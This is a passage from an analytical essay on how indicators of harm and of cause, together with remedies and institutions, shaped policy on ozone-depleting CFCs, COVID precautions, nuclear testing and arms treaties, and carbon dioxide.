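Scientists later used regional measurements to trace about half of the excess to eastern China, Science News reported. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. NOAA (2021), the US agency whose scientists led the original study, attributed 60 percent of the decline, plus or minus 30 points, to eastern China. It concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

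#### Why the ozone hole gave no warning

Ozone measurements could not have revealed the new emissions so soon. EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry group, calculated that the extra CFC-11 added about 1 percent to the chlorine in the stratosphere. Weather changes the size of the ozone hole by far more than that from one year to the next. The holes of 2016 and 2017 were smaller than usual because the stratosphere over Antarctica was warmer, according to EarthSky (2018). Anyone who judged the treaty only by the size of the hole would have thought it was working unusually well in those years, even though someone was violating it.

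EFCTC also argued that the emissions would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued at the same level. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that continued production would threaten the recovery. If the industry group is right, the early warning saved little ozone, but it still exposed a breach before it could grow. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so governments could not have quickly reversed the effects of a larger one.

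According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the treaty's members responded by reminding one another of their duty to report and asking their scientific panels to look for the source. They also began to extend air measurements to more regions, Ray Weiss, a scientist in one of the monitoring networks, said in a University of Bristol release (2021).

It is less certain that the discovery caused the fall in emissions. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park and colleagues (2021) write that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps owing to timely reporting" and later action by Chinese industry and government. They date the decline in production to 2017 and 2018. Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the publicity.

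The measurements were also early only compared with ozone. Emissions began to rise around 2013, and the discovery came five years later. In that time, factories may have added up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the foam and other products in eastern China, which will leak it for years. According to idw, a German science news service, emissions from eastern China could not explain the whole global excess, so some of the source may remain unknown.

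### Whether a frightening cause makes people give up

The record of CFC-11 had to be convincing to governments and factory inspectors. An indicator meant for the public has a further difficulty, because people who see a frightening number can conclude that precautions are useless.

Akesson and colleagues found some evidence of this in an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain in late March 2020. They told one group that a person with the virus would typically infect two others, told a second group that the number was five, and gave a control group neither figure. Both figures came from published studies, which disagreed at the time.

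At first, participants thought on average that one carrier would infect 28 people, while experts put the number between one and six. After the messages, the average belief was 21 in the group that had read "two", 26 in the group that had read "five" and 29 in the control group. Many people clearly did not accept or understand the figure they had read.

People who read "five" were 2.3 percentage points less likely than people who read "two" to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk in the coming week. The two groups' beliefs about infectiousness differed by about five infections. Dividing the first difference by the second gives a drop of about 0.5 points for each extra infection people believed in. This assumes that the messages affected intentions only by changing those beliefs, which is plausible because the messages were otherwise the same.

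#### How fatalism could be rational

Akesson and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that someone thinks they have of catching the virus even if they stay away from friends, for instance while shopping for food. Let *q* be the chance of catching it from friends if they do meet them. If the two risks are independent, a person who meets friends has a total risk of p + q − pq. Meeting friends therefore adds:

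(p + q − pq) − p = q(1 − p)

A more infectious virus raises both *q*, which makes meeting friends more dangerous, and *p*, which makes staying away less useful. If someone puts *p* at 50 percent and *q* at 60 percent, meeting friends adds 30 percentage points to their risk. If they then decide the virus is more infectious and raise both figures by 20 points, meeting friends adds only 24 points, so they have less reason to stay away even though they are more afraid.

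A more infectious virus does not always have this effect. In the model, a small rise in perceived infectiousness makes people less careful if and only if:

p + λq > 1

where λ is how fast *p* rises with perceived infectiousness, divided by how fast *q* does. If both rise equally fast, people must believe that they have at least a 75 percent chance of infection if they socialise. Someone who starts from *p* = 10 percent and *q* = 20 percent, and adds 20 points to each, sees the added risk go up from 18 points to 28 and has more reason to be careful. But if *p* rises much faster than *q*, even people who think infection unlikely can become fatalistic, because staying away loses its value faster than meeting friends becomes dangerous.

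The experiment did not measure *p* or *q*, so it does not confirm this explanation. Akesson and colleagues mention another possibility, that people who think a virus is very infectious assume others will catch it whatever they do, and so see less social value in their own efforts.

#### How much the objection proves

The effect per extra infection is small. About 93 percent of the group that read "two" said they would avoid people at high risk, which left little room for improvement. The drop in frequent handwashing two months later was 0.26 points per infection. The estimates for handwashing in the coming week and for working from home were not statistically significant. Akesson and colleagues still consider the main effect surprisingly large, because people overestimated infectiousness by more than 20 infections. If the relationship held over that range, correcting the error would make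 them about 10 points more likely to avoid people at high risk.

All these results are stated intentions, and the experiment did not track what people then did. Goolsbee and Syverson's phone records showed Americans staying away from shops in the same weeks, so if fatalism was common, it did not prevent that.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against cause-showing indicators than it first seems. Both messages lowered people's estimates because both figures were far below what people already believed. The danger Akesson and colleagues identify comes from exaggerated beliefs about the cause, and they recommend publishing accurate figures. An accurate figure could still discourage people if the true risk were very high.

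*How People Use Information About Changes in Infections and Disease Prevalence* (Jung and Albarracín, 2023) reports four later experiments, run between August 2020 and May 2021, in which people saw graphs of an unnamed disease. Rising infections increased both perceived risk and the intention to take precautions. When the graphs differed in both direction and total cases, people relied more on whether infections were rising or falling than on the total. These experiments also measured intentions rather than actions, and people may find it easier to be careful about an unnamed disease than about one that is closing their workplace.

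The fatalism model implies a way to avoid discouraging people. If a precaution works well, *p* stays low for anyone who takes it, and a more infectious virus makes the precaution more valuable. An indicator of the cause could therefore appear with a remedy and a figure for how much the remedy reduces the risk. Akesson and colleagues did not vary the information about remedies in their messages, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same estimate of infectiousness and telling only some of them how well distancing works.

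The remedy must also be effective enough. Tovissodé and Baumgaertner (2024), in *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves*, simulated an epidemic in which people could respond to current infections, to the trend or to both. People who watched the trend could start wearing masks earlier, but they stopped earlier once new cases began to fall. When masks gave 50 percent protection or less, people's response did not control the epidemic, whichever information they used.

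## The view that attribution, remedies and institutions matter more than the indicator

People who hold the third view think a better indicator of either kind leaves people better informed or more frightened without changing policy, unless there is also an agreed cause, an affordable remedy and an institution able to act. In their view, politics works much like the simulated epidemic in which masks were too weak.

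On this view, the usual contrast between the ozone map and the carbon dioxide curve is misleading, because the two problems would probably have ended differently even if the public had seen the same kind of picture for both. Industry could replace CFCs cheaply, but in the 1990s there was no cheap replacement for coal and oil.

### How an indicator enters politics

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how these conditions combine in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, traces it to an earlier "garbage can" theory, in which problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system at the same time:

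- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, whether or not anyone in power wants them yet.
- The politics stream contains the public mood, changes of government and the balance of interest groups.

When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and "policy entrepreneurs", people with a proposal ready, can push it through. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, stresses that a window requires these people as well as a problem.

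Indicators enter policymaking through the problem stream. They can convince officials that something is getting worse, but they don't supply a workable proposal or the votes to pass one. Many changes in official statistics therefore lead to no action, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* points out, and interest groups and agencies use the numbers that help the proposals they already favour. Policy & Politics' *Data Matters…Sometimes* describes organised interests competing to have their own statistic accepted as the measure of a problem.

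This competition makes it harder to judge an indicator by its record. If a coalition that already has a remedy also promotes the most striking picture of the harm, striking pictures will tend to accompany successful reforms without having caused them.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to past decisions than to future ones. After a reform has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. A firmer test needs a measure of the remedy's cost and value that doesn't depend on knowing the result.

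### What the two treaties offered the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) why the United States led the way on ozone but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. He compared the benefits and costs that analysts expected each treaty to bring to the United States alone. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for the Montreal Protocol on ozone and 1990 prices for Kyoto. The last column divides benefits by costs.

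| | US benefits | US costs | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | about $170 |
| United States makes Montreal's cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | about $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | about 4 cents |
| United States makes Kyoto's cuts alone | 0 | 325 | nothing |

The Montreal figures came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled the chemicals. The Kyoto figures came from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for China, India or other developing countries.

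A picture of harm can raise the amount people would pay to end it, but it can't increase the share of the harm that a particular treaty would prevent. If Americans had seen a map of climate damage as vivid as the ozone hole, they might have valued a stable climate more, but the perceived benefits of the Kyoto Protocol would have needed to rise 27-fold to match its costs. For the United States acting alone, the estimated benefit was zero, and no increase in concern would change that. The benefits of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could have been 170 times smaller and still covered its cost.

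Sunstein also cites Nordhaus and Boyer's projections that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its national income and Africa 3.9 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent. The two largest emitters had relatively little to lose, so even a perfect harm-showing indicator would have shown most of the damage in other countries.

Britain offers a partial check, since its government had access to the same science as the United States. Britain resisted strict limits on CFCs, which it exported and which a British company, Imperial Chemical Industries, produced on a large scale. On greenhouse gases, Britain supported limits and the United States resisted them, a reversal that Orszag and Dinan (2008) also note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Kyoto required less of Britain than it seemed to, because by 1997 British emissions were already 5 percent below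 their 1990 level. However, the comparison doesn't hold public opinion constant. Most Europeans paid little attention to ozone at first, and Sunstein reports that British policy changed later, when public opinion did.

The cost-benefit figures are also rougher than they look in the table. Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases, and says he is describing how officials saw their interests at the time, whatever the true values were. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy, so the senators could not have relied on them. The estimates can only stand in for a general impression that Kyoto was a bad bargain. The estimated cost also ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade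 emission permits, though even the lowest figure was more than seven times the expected benefit.

Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals until the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost. This finding helped settle the argument, and it depended on a forecast of the deaths that the Montreal Protocol would prevent. To make that forecast, the economists needed an estimate of the harm, a link between the chemicals and the cancers, and a remedy whose effect they could predict.

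### Why countries joined and stayed in

Sunstein's comparison explains why the United States wanted a treaty on ozone, but it explains less well why almost every other country joined, including those with little to gain. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and still require large emissions cuts, and that the Kyoto Protocol did none of these.

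Barrett, an economist, shows how the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target fails. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so one that had missed its target could hold out for a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the next target and postpone the penalty again. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 30 percent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

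The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until staying out made little sense. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

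Barrett cites an estimate that the ozone treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because CFCs also warm the planet. Governments made those cuts to protect ozone, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the treaty's design from the effect of the ozone hole.

In 2016, in Kigali, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate but don't destroy ozone. The ozone hole gave them no reason to do this, so they were acting on global warming, which had failed to prompt deep cuts under the Kyoto Protocol. This time, the members already had a working treaty and were regulating a small industry that could switch to other gases. The case supports the third view, although concern about the climate had also grown since 1997. It doesn't show whether the institution or the available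 substitutes mattered more.

Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to target than CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, according to Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, housing, farming and transport everywhere. Magraw (2008) criticised Sunstein for underestimating this difference. Grundmann, a sociologist, calls ozone a "tame" problem, meaning people can recognise a solution when they see one, and climate change a "wicked" problem, where even the definition of success is disputed.

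Grundmann also casts some doubt on the need for attribution. In 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a major scientific report found that ozone was declining worldwide, but he says it contained no consensus on the causes. Sunstein writes that the same report confirmed CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Both can be right, since the hole and the worldwide decline are different things. If both are, governments with a cheap remedy were willing to act before scientists had fully settled the causes.

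### Three reactor accidents

If visible harm were enough to produce international action, similar disasters should lead to similar agreements. The Option Space compared nuclear accidents, ozone depletion and several epidemics to judge whether an AI disaster would lead to treaties.

| Accident | What people saw | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | A partial meltdown that released almost no radiation; about 140,000 people left the area | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
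| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 116,000 people evacuated at first; fallout from Ukraine to Scandinavia and Germany | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | An accident with the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl | A non-binding action plan |

After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules. The Option Space argues that these governments saw no need for a treaty because the accident had exposed faults that Americans could correct on their own.

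The Soviet government kept the Chernobyl explosion secret, and workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation two days later. No international law had obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Soviet Union already belonged to, had the lawyers and nuclear experts to draft one convention on early notification and another on assistance. The Option Space says that governments would probably have needed years to agree if they had first had to create such a body.

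Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl can't show which of the rival views is right. Chernobyl did far more damage, so anyone who thinks visible harm drives action would also expect a stronger response to it. Chernobyl and Fukushima are a better comparison because both had the highest severity rating. Only Chernobyl led to new binding agreements, so severe and visible harm was not enough to produce them. The IAEA's existence can't explain the difference either, because it existed during all three accidents. One possible reason is that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap by 2011. The Option Space mentions Fukushima only briefly and does not examine this explanation.

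From its cases, the newsletter draws five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

1. A trusted institution with technical expertise already exists.
2. The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political incentives favour cooperation.
5. A technical or legal solution is ready to use.

The second condition means different things in different cases. For ozone, it concerns which chemicals did the damage. For COVID-19, The Option Space points to the dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. People could know what was killing them without settling that dispute, though it affected whom they blamed. The fourth condition is close to circular, because the clearest sign that governments were willing to cooperate is that they cooperated.

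The study also has nearly as many conditions as cases, so it can't show which conditions mattered. The Option Space chose well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI, which leaves out disasters that people forgot because nothing followed. It counts Three Mile Island as producing no agreement, although the accident transformed American regulation. The newsletter itself calls the result a rough map, not a predictive model. A stronger study would take a complete list of disasters and have researchers score the conditions before learning what governments had done.

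### When harm produces its own remedies

Visible harm may be the reason people create remedies and institutions, which the third view treats as separate from the indicator. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but the American nuclear industry founded an inspection body afterwards. That body became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which reactor operators set up after Chernobyl.

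The low cost of replacing CFCs has a similar history. In the 1970s, American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after hearing warnings about ozone. Sunstein writes that public concern and the regulations that followed pushed the main American producers to look for substitutes. The Montreal Protocol looked so cheap in the late 1980s partly because people had been worried a decade earlier. Their worry came from a theory about chlorine and a forecast of skin cancer, since nobody had yet discovered the ozone hole.

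The ozone hole may still have been decisive. Mario Molina, one of the chemists who had identified the danger from CFCs, told Science News that action had been far from certain in the mid-1980s, and called it lucky, in a sense, that "something really big happened". Grundmann, who rejects the idea that science drove the treaty, accepts that the hole focused policymakers' attention. Sunstein concedes that a vivid climate disaster might be enough, and might even be necessary, to change American attitudes.

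Institutions do not always need a disaster to form, however. The Option Space notes that governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before anything serious had gone wrong in either place.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to know when the remedies and institutions appeared. They could track patents for substitutes, research spending and the relevant agencies' budgets for some years before and after a harm became visible, and compare them with similar fields where no such harm appeared. If visible harm creates remedies, these figures should rise faster in the affected field afterwards. If the third view is right, there should be no faster rise, and governments should turn out to have acted mainly where the figures were already high.

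The answer may depend on how long researchers wait. Diplomats who wrote two conventions in five months had to use an existing agency, whereas chemical companies had about a decade between the first warnings and the Montreal Protocol to look for a replacement for CFCs.

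## What happened with ozone, nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide

An indicator can't have influenced a decision made before the indicator was published. Dates therefore provide a simple check on the three views. For each major decision about ozone, nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide, one can ask which indicators the public could see at the time and whether they showed harm or only a cause.

### Ozone policy before the hole

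| Date | Step | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Chemists publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | No measured loss |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays | No measured loss |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which sets no binding limits | No measured loss |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the ozone hole | A loss over Antarctica from an unknown cause |
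| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | The hole, now on television; cause still unproven |
| Two weeks later | An Antarctic expedition reports high levels of chlorine | Strong evidence of the cause |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel reports losses over populated regions; DuPont decides to stop making CFCs | Losses over North America, Europe and Asia |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs by 2000 | The same losses, with CFCs widely accepted as the cause of the hole |

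Scientists first linked CFCs to ozone loss through theory. In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of rocket exhaust, concluded that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. They thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and frees their chlorine.

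In 1977, the US Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency didn't have to prove that damage had occurred. The American ban on CFCs in most aerosols, which Grundmann dates to 1977, took effect in 1978. A Macmillan textbook reports that several other countries, including Canada, also banned them that year.

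The harm figures of the time did not support this policy. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the treaty, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation even suggested a decline.

The aerosol ban also led American companies to complain that European producers, who faced no such ban, had an unfair advantage. According to Grundmann, this demand for equal treatment became an important argument in the negotiations, and may explain why American producers began to reconsider their opposition to controls in 1986 while European producers kept resisting.

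### The discovery at Halley Bay

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 percent below its 1960s level. Early spring readings in Antarctica had been around 300 Dobson Units, according to NOAA, so a 40 percent fall implies roughly 180 units, well below the 220-unit threshold that now defines the ozone hole. *Recent measurements of Antarctic ozone depletion* (Gardiner and Shanklin, 1986) found that the minimum in October 1985 was at least as deep as the one in 1984.

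The Japan Meteorological Agency had also published low readings, but few people noticed them, and the British article attracted little attention at first. Farman later recalled that the first important public reactions came after NASA released its satellite maps that autumn. The article contained a plain graph of readings from one station, while NASA's maps used a few contrasting colours with sharp edges, which made a gradual decline in ozone towards the pole look like a hole. *The New York Times* printed one of the maps in black and white on 7 November 1985, and television programmes later showed colour animations.

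This sequence supports the view that people respond to visible damage, but the maps also confirmed the British readings with a different instrument and showed that the loss covered the whole continent. Press coverage stayed modest compared with that of the Chernobyl accident or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *New Scientist* published many articles on ozone between the discovery and the Montreal Protocol, but none included a picture of the hole.

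Satellites had been recording the ozone loss for years before anyone displayed it. Benedick says that their computers automatically rejected the readings because they were so far below what the models predicted. But NASA's team had produced experimental maps by late 1984, so some of its scientists had evidently seen the decline.

A chlorine record would have shown a change much earlier. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than 2, before anyone could detect an effect on ozone. However, no one could have known from the chlorine figures alone that a collapse was near, because no model had predicted one.

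### Did the hole influence the Montreal Protocol?

Benedick describes the Montreal Protocol as preventive action rather than a response to damage. When the formal talks began in December 1986, most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have a natural cause. American officials feared that contradictory evidence from Antarctica could endanger the negotiations, so the delegates relied on predictions of average ozone loss worldwide. The written records are consistent with his account. Scientists were flying through the hole during the final round in September 1987, and the delegates signed without seeing their latest results.

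The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). According to Parson's (1997) summary in *International Environmental Negotiations*, she argued that the ozone hole was crucial even though negotiators claimed not to be considering it, because it made some interpretations of the science more acceptable than others. The evidence allowed several interpretations. For example, predictions of ozone loss depended on the assumed growth of CFC production, and in 1986 attention shifted to what would happen if production kept growing for decades. On Litfin's account, a sudden loss that nobody had predicted would have made the more optimistic assumptions harder to defend.

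Participants' memories give her some support. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole. One delegate compared the experience to a trial in which the judge strikes out a statement after the jury has heard it. Watson later told an interviewer that the hole's size and yearly return had affected the negotiators, especially those from the European Community, the main opponent of strict limits.

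These accounts are compatible up to a point, since the hole could have alarmed negotiators even if they left it out of their calculations. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the discovery. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2015 that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. UKRI, a public body, funds the British Antarctic Survey, so it has reason to favour a high estimate.

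The dates suggest that the discovery of the ozone hole had a smaller effect on timing. Governments agreed in March 1985, two months before the hole became public, to aim for a protocol within two years. The discovery may have done more to increase the size of the cuts. In the talks before the Vienna Convention, the United States had mainly wanted other countries to restrict aerosols. By late 1986, it was proposing to cut CFCs by up to 95 percent, and the Montreal Protocol required 50 percent. But the predictions based on continued growth also appeared in this period and could have had the same effect. Litfin's evidence can't separate these influences, and Parson notes that she acknowledged her approach can't test rival explanations.

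### From a partial cut to a ban

*Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (1995) lists the theoretical work, field observations and laboratory experiments that together established chlorine from CFCs as the main cause of the hole. Much of this evidence came after the signing. About two weeks later, the Antarctic expedition announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. According to Macmillan, Susan Solomon's definitive studies followed in 1988.

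The closest match between a harm figure and a decision came that March. On 4 March, the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told three senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, an international panel reported that ozone had declined between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The *Guardian* reported the decision on 26 March, according to Columbia University's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism*.

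The panel had found ozone damage over places where DuPont's customers lived. Benedick says its report also implicated CFCs beyond dispute, but Grundmann denies that it did so for the worldwide decline. DuPont had commercial reasons too, because the Montreal Protocol was about to halve its market and a company with substitutes could gain from a ban.

Litfin found that after 1987 negotiators increasingly compared policies by their effect on chlorine in the stratosphere, because scientists agreed more about chlorine than about its effect on ozone. Studies suggested that chlorine had to fall from about 3 parts per billion to 2, its level in the early 1970s, before the ozone hole could close. The hole had alerted governments to the problem, and they could then use the chlorine level as a target, much as the European agency's account of indicators would predict.

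Politicians also acted on a warning of harm that never appeared. In early 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 to demand a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Reason pointed out that the danger had passed within a month of the warning. The earlier deadline stayed, and other industrialised countries adopted it that November. In one of the histories that Parson reviews, Patrick Szell describes a general pattern in which supporters of strict controls used periods of alarm to pass measures that opponents could not reverse once concern faded.

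### Strontium-90 and the test ban

Nuclear weapons posed two related dangers, but harm was visible from only one. Radioactive fallout from weapons tests was already contaminating food, while a nuclear war, which would kill far more people, had not happened.

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters strontium-90. Rain carries it down to the grass that cows eat, and it reaches children through milk. Fallout became a political issue after an American test in March 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The US Public Health Service began monitoring milk in 1957, and in 1959 *Consumer Reports* published measurements from about 50 cities.

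In December 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth. They eventually collected about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Among children born in the early 1950s, those born later had more strontium-90 in their teeth.

Baby teeth were a slow indicator of fallout. Children begin to lose them at about six, so the 1961 results described children born well before the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962. The survey's best-known finding was that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. Researchers could not have measured this until years after the test ban. Milk gave readings within weeks, so it was a better guide to current fallout.

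Neither measure counted illness. Scientists disagreed about how many cancers fallout would cause, and doctors could not have told those cases from other cancers. Parents could object to radioactive milk while that dispute was unsettled.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. They agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, but they could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. In the preamble, they said they wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". All three stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, the average yearly dose from fallout fell by more than 90 percent between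 1963 and 2000.

### The larger danger after 1963

The arms race continued. In Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's widely used estimates, the world's stockpiles grew from about 33,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 64,000 in 1986. The United States also carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, underground. Governments may have removed the harm people could see and left the greater danger in place.

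The treaty's terms support this inference, because governments drew the line between permitted and forbidden tests partly by where the contamination went. The public's later behaviour also supports it. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that American interest in nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the test ban created an illusion that the risk had diminished. People also had no official count of warheads. The US government kept its totals secret for decades and did not release a complete series until 2010, and the Soviet Union never published one.

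But the treaty might have had the same limits if nobody had measured strontium. Governments could detect an atmospheric test from abroad, but seismologists could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Radioactive debris made atmospheric tests both harmful and easy to detect, so a ban limited to what governments could verify would have covered much the same tests as one limited to visible harm.

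American commanders also wanted to keep developing weapons, and President John F. Kennedy promised the Senate a vigorous programme of underground tests. He had told the public in July 1963 that the treaty would not end the danger of war or reduce the country's need for arms. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both sides a reason to seek an agreement that was unrelated to fallout in milk.

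Fallout measurements therefore help explain why so many people wanted a test ban, but they explain the ban's limits less well. The evidence also doesn't show that the ban took the place of a treaty on warheads, since neither side was close to agreeing to one in 1963. But if the illusion Boyer describes was real, a government can reduce public pressure over a large danger by fixing the part people can see.

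### How warheads became the unit of arms treaties

Governments later chose units they could count, which were not always the ones that mattered most. In the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Satellite photographs could show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

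In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union limited warheads directly, to 6,000 each. To count them, the negotiators assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Under New START, signed in 2010, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, and inspectors could check the actual number on a selected missile. Bombers still counted as one each, and the limit excluded short-range weapons and warheads in storage. The treaty's single permitted extension ended in February 2026.

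Some reductions were made outside these treaties. In 1991, both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel, non-binding announcements. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, of which about 9,614 were in military stockpiles for possible use. The stockpile figure is comparable to the peak of 64,000, because the total also includes retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

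These cuts show that governments can reduce a danger without a rising count of victims, because no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People had, however, seen depictions of the harm a nuclear war might cause. In 1983, scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him greatly depressed. It is uncertain how much this influenced him, because the largest cuts came as the Soviet Union was changing and then collapsing. The warhead count made the cuts easier to negotiate and verify, but it had been available, at least as an estimate, during two decades in which it rose.

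### The carbon dioxide curve and three climate treaties

Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa was at 315.7 parts per million when Keeling's record began in March 1958, and its monthly average first passed 430 in May 2025. Yearly averages give a fairer comparison, because the concentration peaks each May, before plants in the Northern Hemisphere begin their summer growth. They rose from 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 425 in 2024. By 2021, the worldwide average was about 50 percent above its 1750 level, according to NOAA's *Is depletion of the ozone layer the principal cause of global climate change?*.

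Governments adopted three major climate agreements during that rise, each with a different kind of goal.

| Agreement | What the goal measures | Mauna Loa average that year |
|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Concentration of greenhouse gases, with no figure | 357 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrialised countries' emissions: about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012 | 364 |
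| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Global temperature: well below 2°C of warming, aiming for 1.5°C | 401 |

In the 1950s, many researchers assumed that the oceans would quickly absorb most of the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil. Keeling found that the concentration in the atmosphere rose every year, and scientists later used different forms of carbon in the air to confirm that fossil fuels were responsible. By 1965, advisers were using his data to warn President Lyndon Johnson that the climate might change measurably by 2000. In the 1992 convention, governments made it their ultimate objective to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, which Keeling had measured for carbon dioxide, at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system".

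They did not say what that level was. Grundmann notes that proposals ranged from below 350 to about 500 parts per million, and that nobody expected a return to the pre-industrial 280. The proposals varied partly because scientists were unsure how much warming a given concentration would cause. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually raise the temperature by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. It has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Governments did have a clear benchmark for ozone, the chlorine level before the hole appeared.

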